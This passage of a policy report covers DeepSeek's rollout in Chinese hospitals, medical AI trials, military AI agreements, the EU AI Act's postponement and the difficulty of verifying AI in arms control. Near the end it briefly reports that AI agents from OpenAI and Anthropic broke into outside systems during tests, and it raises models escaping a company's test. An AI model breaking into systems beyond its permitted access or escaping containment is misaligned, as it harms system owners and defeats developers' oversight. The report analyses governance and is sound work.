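Later measurements partly support the warning. Yang and colleagues gave seven models real patient records from ten Chinese hospitals and asked for a diagnosis. DeepSeek-R1, the version most hospitals named, was fully correct in 30 of 47 cases (64%), matching the best American model in the test. With so few cases, its true rate could be between about a half and three quarters.

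Completely wrong answers were rare, with no model giving more than three. More often, a model left out one of the patient's illnesses, for instance reporting heart failure but not high blood pressure, or named a specific disease without enough evidence. A doctor who already knows the patient may easily catch such errors, but one using the model as a shortcut may miss them because most of the answer is right. The models date from early 2025, so current ones probably do better, but hospitals were installing these models at the time.

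DeepSeek has also done well at checking radiology reports for mistakes. *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models* found that DeepSeek caught 89% of the mistakes in a test set of real reports. This is a safer use of an unreliable system because a radiologist has already written the report and can reject a bad correction.

### Installed, but not always used

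There is good evidence that many of these systems went unused and so could not have harmed anyone. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed 571 medical staff at 102 Chinese institutions. Although 43% said their institution had installed DeepSeek, 80% of all respondents had never used it to write clinical notes. The respondents were volunteers, and they may have used DeepSeek for other tasks.

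Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, called DeepSeek's spread "shallow, narrow, and slow". Many institutions bought machines with the model already installed. According to ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, suppliers complained that these machines often couldn't serve enough users at once in large hospitals, and that small hospitals' computer systems were too outdated to connect to them. Few customers bought a second machine.

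The early risk was therefore probably smaller than the number of installations suggests, but it has likely grown since. By October 2026, some community clinics had built AI prompts into the screens that doctors already used, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The state news agency also reported that a health app from the technology company Ant Group had served more than five million residents.

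### Regulators who push and restrain

Chinese authorities reacted quickly to some uses. On 25 February 2025, 15 days after the first hospital's announcement, health officials in Hunan province banned online clinics from using AI to generate prescriptions (Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025)). In August 2026 a national ethics committee issued guidelines for research on AI in medical imaging. Under them, doctors still make the final decision, nobody may treat an AI output as a final diagnosis, and developers may not exaggerate a model's performance (Xinhua's *China issues ethical guidelines for AI medical imaging* (2026)).

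The same government wants AI to be used much more widely. In November 2025, the National Health Commission and four other authorities set a goal of making AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment basically universal in primary care by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025).

Jiang and colleagues see a gap between these two efforts, because China's rules on generative AI bind the companies that supply a model much more than the hospitals that install it. That may be changing, as the Italian Trade Agency's *Newsletter Healthcare* (2026) describes new Chinese rules that require clinical validation before AI can assist with a diagnosis, and review by a hospital ethics committee when the software changes. A trade newsletter is weak evidence of what the rules require, and this one does not cover how officials will enforce them.

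### National pride, cost or too few doctors?

Chinese hospitals began to install DeepSeek in the same weeks that it became a symbol of Chinese success against American technology, so national pride is an obvious possible reason for its adoption. The effect of pride is difficult to separate from that of the model's practical advantages, because it was also free and hospitals could run it without sending patient data off-site.

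Price alone can't explain why Chinese hospitals adopted DeepSeek. Alibaba had offered free models before 2025, yet few hospitals used language models. DeepSeek was more capable and far more famous. Jiang and colleagues think that social media put hospitals under pressure to adopt it quickly or look backward. On this account, hospitals were competing with other hospitals nearby. *Shanghai's Top Hospitals Race to Deploy Medical LLMs* (Qian, 2025) describes leading hospitals in the city building their own models to keep up. Jiang and colleagues mention global competition only as something that could make the pressure worse.

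China has a shortage of doctors, and rural patients often travel hundreds of miles to crowded city hospitals because they do not trust local clinics. The Wire China cites a study in which Baidu's Ernie Bot was right 77% of the time about asthma and a common heart condition, compared with 25% for doctors in one small city. The bot also ordered unnecessary tests and unsuitable drugs at alarming rates. Still, where care is that poor, a mediocre AI system could be a great improvement.

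Liu and colleagues found that 48% of respondents in the wealthy east reported an installation, compared with 23% in the west, where doctors are scarcer. Staff shortages would have produced the opposite pattern, so they explain the rush of early 2025 less well than they explain the government's plans for village clinics. The rush seems to have come from a cheap and capable product combined with fear of looking out of date.

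The American case points the same way, because hospitals there adopted both versions of Epic's model without any foreign rival to beat.

### A trial that went well

Some medical AI has passed a much harder test. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast cancer screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every X-ray. With it, the AI first scored each image for risk, and usually only the riskiest went to two radiologists, while the rest went to one.

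Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings, and false alarms hardly rose. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers found between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones that screening missed. Results published in 2026 showed 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that the AI group was no worse off.

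A country that screens a million women a year would find about 1,400 more cancers at screening with the AI method, so each year of waiting delays those diagnoses. But health services know this only because of the trial, which took about four years from the first patient to the main detection results. Developers would replace a language model several times in that period. The trial also tested one narrow task, with a radiologist reading every image, so its success is weak evidence of how well a general chatbot would suggest treatments.

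### When medical errors could become destabilising

A fault in a widely shared model could kill many people without any hospital noticing. Suppose a bad update delays treatment by an hour for 100,000 sepsis patients, of whom 15% would have died anyway. If the delay raises deaths by 4%, from 15,000 to 15,600, the 600 extra deaths would average less than one per hospital across 731 hospitals. Only somebody who compared data from many hospitals could detect such a correlated failure.

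Hospitals that download DeepSeek share its faults unless they retrain it, like banks that download the same model. The second version of Epic's sepsis model is less exposed to this problem than the first, because each hospital can train its own copy.

If staff lose skills, a health system could become dependent on AI that it cannot fully trust. Budzyń and colleagues reported an early sign of this in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, from four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help spot growths in the bowel. When the centres examined patients without AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of them, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. The study was not randomised, and a heavier workload or a different mix of patients might explain part of the fall. The doctors were also experienced, and trainees who had always worked with AI might never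 acquire the skill. In Liu and colleagues' survey, 74% of staff saw DeepSeek as valuable for training young doctors.

An epidemic changes the mix of patients, so a model trained in normal times may misjudge them just when staff have less time to check its output. This happened in a mild form in April 2020, when the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts because COVID-19 had changed its patient population and the model was raising spurious alarms (Finlayson et al., *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2021). The hospital could do this safely because its doctors and nurses still knew how to look for sepsis themselves. A village clinic that had relied on AI for ten years might have nobody who could take over.

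## Agreements and laws meant to prevent early deployment

A government that holds back a military system may fear that its rivals will deploy theirs, so states have tried to restrain one another with joint promises about AI. Almost none of these promises are legally binding. Binding rules exist mainly for civilian uses. The European Union has written the most detailed ones, but it postponed many of them days before they were due to apply.

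### Human control over nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Biden's national security adviser called it the first such statement by the two countries.

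The statement included no inspections and no penalty for breaking it. It was also easy to make, because neither government had said it wanted a machine to decide whether to launch. It may still be useful, since an official who opposes automating part of the launch process can now point to a public commitment by the president.

Two other nuclear-armed states, France and the United Kingdom, have made a similar but broader pledge. It covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", as quoted in the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Under the American and Chinese wording, an AI system could detect a launch, judge it to be an attack and draft possible responses, as long as a person made the final choice. The French and British wording also requires human involvement in those earlier steps, although an officer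 reading the system's summary might be enough.

A government can keep this promise by having a human make the decision, but its risk of acting on a false alarm can still vary widely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI warning system falsely but convincingly reports an attack once every ten years. If leaders have independent evidence and reject 99% of these reports, they will act on a false one about once in 1,000 years. If all their evidence has passed through the same system and they reject only 80%, they will act on one about once in 50 years.

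### How the nuclear powers voted

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demands human control and oversight over the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, including warning and planning as well as the order to launch. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice. The resolution is not legally binding, and no nuclear-armed state voted for it.

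*Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports how countries voted and why. The United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea voted against the text, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves before the Assembly did. The United States, the United Kingdom and France objected that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command.

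That objection has some merit, because the resolution mentions that AI could help to verify disarmament but not that it could reduce false alarms. However, the resolution calls for human control of systems that use AI, not a ban on them, so a government could have supported it and still used AI to check warnings. A more likely difficulty is that the resolution covers much more than the final decision, including systems that these governments prefer to keep secret.

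RSIS notes that there is no agreed definition of human control or oversight, and no agreed way to hold a government accountable for systems it won't describe. In December 2026, the 75 countries that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons repeated the call for human control at a conference, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. The nuclear powers did not attend.

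### Promises about other military uses

The Biden administration launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. Digital Watch's *Biden and Xi reach agreement to restrict AI in nuclear weapons decisions* counts more than 20 endorsing countries, though the US State Department's list later passed 50. Endorsing governments promise, among other things, to test systems throughout their working life, train staff to guard against automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

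Those rules would have addressed much of what went wrong with Patriot if the US Army had followed them in 2003. But three years after the United States wrote the declaration, some of its officers reportedly expected the Maven targeting system to catch outdated records, which it was not designed to do. A commitment to train people does little unless someone checks that the training happened.

A series of summits on responsible military AI produced similar statements:

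| Statement | Who supported it | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Russia, which the hosts did not invite |
| US political declaration, 2023 | More than 50 countries by late 2024 | China and Russia |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries, including the United States | China |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries attending | The United States and China |

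Support has therefore shrunk, and the two countries with the most advanced AI have left. Reuters reported that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, saw governments as caught in a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to be the only ones to accept them.

The United States also changed its position at the United Nations, voting for a general resolution on military AI in 2024 and against a similar one in 2025, as Klare (2025) explains in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Its delegation said the later text risked "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. The 2025 resolution only urged states to study the risks and meet for three days of talks. According to the United Nations, it passed by 167 votes to 5, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi also voting against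 it. A change of president was enough to reverse the American vote, which is a weakness of any promise that has not become law.

### Autonomous weapons and the Trump–Xi understanding

A binding treaty on autonomous weapons is not imminent. In November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, nations agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

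The choice of forum explains part of this failure. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows that the subject can attract a large majority in the General Assembly, but the Assembly can only recommend rules. The Geneva talks are held under a convention that can produce binding rules, but its 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. If AI companies release a new model every three months, about eight generations of models will come out during the two-year extension.

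At a summit in Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the two governments' almost identical announcements. The White House wrote of "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", while Beijing wrote of "AI incidents". Neither quoted announcement defines an incident, so it is unclear whether a misdirected drone or a model that escaped from a company's test would count.

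After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The reported agreement is much broader than the 2024 statement. Neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

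The understanding would be hard to keep if taken literally. A Patriot battery under heavy missile attack has to fire faster than a person can approve each shot. The two governments could say that humans are "involved" because an officer turned on the automatic mode, but then the promise would permit the same arrangement under which a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F-18 in 2003.

### Proposals in Washington and London

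Congress could set binding rules for the American armed forces without a foreign agreement. In October 2026 the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which urged lawmakers to add protections to the defence authorisation bill for 2027. The think tank wants the bill to require the Pentagon to uphold safety, ethics and its legal obligations when it develops military AI.

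A law requiring testing would have more force than the Pentagon's own rules, because Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that Congress has not set. It would also outlast a change of defence secretary. But the department has missed its deadlines for earlier testing measures that Congress authorised. A new law would need money for testers, and probably an outside body to confirm that they had done the work.

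In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. A G20 agreement would include the states that matter most, the United States, China and Russia, but its text could be vague because each of them has recently declined to support at least one statement on military AI. According to Business Quarter, Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so British companies may wait some time for binding rules.

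### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest rules for permitted uses to "high-risk" systems, which it classifies by use. One group covers listed uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, sorting emergency calls, and acting as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of electricity, gas or water. A second group covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks under EU law, including many medical devices.

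Before selling a high-risk system, a supplier must:

- identify its risks and reduce them
- check that the training and test data suit the intended use
- write technical documentation and make the system keep logs
- design it so that people can oversee it, understand its limits and resist automation bias
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- show that it meets these requirements, in some cases to an independent body

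Suppliers must then monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. Organisations that use it must assign competent people to oversee it. Together, these duties resemble the assurance that aviation regulators require, but they don't include a numerical target.

The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems would address several faults that earlier cases exposed. Epic's customers relied on the company's own accuracy figures for its sepsis model, whereas a European buyer of a high-risk medical system should receive documented results and a statement of the system's limits. The Act would not have covered Knight Capital's router, because share trading is not on the high-risk list. Separate EU rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to test their programs and to be able to cancel all their open orders at once.

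### Why the EU postponed these duties

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to the regulated products a year later. According to The National Law Review, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It postponed that deadline by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the second by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

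When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it said that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late and that some countries had not yet appointed authorities to enforce the rules. A duty to achieve "appropriate" accuracy is hard to meet or enforce without an agreed way to measure accuracy. The Commission also wanted to cut costs for European companies and make them more competitive.

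Late standards and competition both seem to have mattered. Late standards can justify a delay, but they don't justify leaving companies with no interim duty to publish their test results. The competition is mainly commercial, and it weakened the rules before they applied to any high-risk system.

The delay may also encourage the early deployment that the Act was meant to prevent. Under the 2024 text, most systems already on the market when the rules take effect are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. If that exemption moves with the new dates, suppliers will have a reason to launch before December 2027, because those that wait for better evidence will have to meet the full requirements.

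The Act also excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An army will therefore have no duty under the Act to document a targeting system, even though an electricity company in the same country will have to document an AI safety component. National law and the laws of war still apply to the army, but investigators usually apply the laws of war after people have died, as with the Minab strike.

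### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 4 December 2026, Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both companies' AI agents broke into outside systems during tests.

The investigations would be based on the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the amendment did not postpone in the same way. According to The Next Web, the Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate such models, restrict their sale, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

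Some lawyers argue that the Commission has no power over these incidents because the Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, so the dispute may depend on whether a test becomes a real-world one when the model gets out by accident. If the lawyers are right, the Act has a serious gap, because a very capable model can do harm while its developer is still testing it, before the Act applies.

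### Why software is hard to verify

Arms control has worked best where inspectors could measure something. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart with a detector that measured neutrons from their warheads, a method both sides could check without having to trust each other.

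No comparable instrument exists for AI. Fujimoto and Benz judge that researchers' methods for working out what happens inside neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that experts everywhere would accept. Software is also easy to change, so an army could show inspectors a drone that asks for permission before it fires, then install a different version that evening. Showing inspectors the code would also be risky, because a rival could search it for weaknesses.

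Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, cite three further differences between AI and nuclear weapons from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. AI does not need the large, visible facilities that bombs do, although training the biggest models takes enormous data centres. AI also changes faster than diplomats can negotiate. Nuclear arms control is itself in poor condition, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026.

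Governments have reason to fear that others will cheat on a ban. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspection system, and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for almost two decades. A government that remembers this may refuse to join a ban on a type of military AI even if it would prefer that nobody had it. Similarly, in some of the race models, restraint lasts only if rivals can see each other's progress.

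States could probably verify some physical arrangements, such as whether nuclear bombers carry crews. They could also begin with confidence-building measures, which Fujimoto and Benz describe as reducing risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed limits. A country might publish how it tests its targeting systems or tell others about an exercise with autonomous drones. These steps are modest, but a government loses little by taking them, even if it suspects the other side of lying.

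### Does removing rules help a country win?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that a country that drops its safety rules to win a race makes itself less secure. Abiri calls this policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it depends on three assumptions: that a technical lead will last, that regulation slows innovation, and that moving faster makes a country safer.

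Abiri cites figures from 2024 and 2025 showing that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from nine percent to two percent in 13 months. These figures compare public language models, not military capabilities. Still, if rivals catch up this quickly, a country that gives up its safeguards gains only a very short advantage.

How much a country gives up by testing a system before fielding it depends on how its rival catches up. Suppose testing delays the system by six months. If the rival can only copy the system, and needs three months to do it, the country gets a three-month lead whether it tests or not, and testing only delays that lead. If the rival is developing its own version and will finish four months into the delay, the country that tests will be two months behind. Abiri's argument is strong in the first case and much weaker in the second.

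Abiri relies largely on environmental law for the second assumption. One review of the research found that environmental rules generally had small effects on competitiveness and could encourage cleaner technology. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because regulators knew how to measure exhaust emissions, while there is no agreed measure of an AI agent's reliability.

Abiri argues against the third assumption mostly by pointing to misuse, and warns that deregulation would spread tools for disinformation and biological weapons and eventually lead to systems that nobody can control. Faulty military systems support the conclusion more directly, because they often endanger people on their own side first. Both aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003 belonged to the coalition operating it.

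Those who favour lighter rules have good replies. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". Abiri defends well-designed regulation, but governments also write bad rules, such as requiring a security approval that takes a year while the software goes out of date. AI also spreads quickly, and if a dangerous model is available from another country, a domestic ban burdens local companies and barely slows an attacker.

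That last reply is a good argument against rules on what companies may develop or publish. It is a weak argument against rules on what a country's own army, banks and hospitals must check before they rely on a system, because an untested system is no more accurate when a rival skips tests too.

### Measures that do not need a rival's consent

A government can do a good deal without an agreement, most clearly by testing its own AI systems. Tests take time and money, and in a war a short delay may lead to deaths, but the country that pays for the tests also gets most of the benefit. It can shorten the delay by hiring more testers. It can also keep separate sensors to check an AI system's warnings, and limit what its AI agents have permission to do.

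Incident reporting works the same way. Suppose a fault in a medical model harms one patient in 5,000. A hospital that uses it on 1,000 patients a year will see one case every five years on average and will probably put it down to bad luck. If 200 such hospitals pool their reports, they will see about 40 cases a year, and somebody can look for the cause. Armed forces could pool reports between their own units without publishing them. The EU Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days, and within two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure.

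A crisis hotline depends on the other side answering, but it doesn't require either government to limit its weapons or trust the other's promises. If a drone crosses a border because of a software fault, its owner can say so before the other side responds. The other side may not believe the message, and a call is too slow to stop systems that react within seconds. The other side may also decline the call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on will be useful only if officials practise using it in calm periods.

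None of these measures protects a country from a fault in its rival's systems. If a foreign army's AI mistakes a training flight for an attack, careful testing at home will not prevent the response. A country therefore has a selfish reason to help its rivals make their systems safer, provided that this does not also make those systems better weapons. The United States tried something similar with the coded locks it began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the early 1960s to prevent unauthorised use. American officials described the idea in public in 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would copy it.
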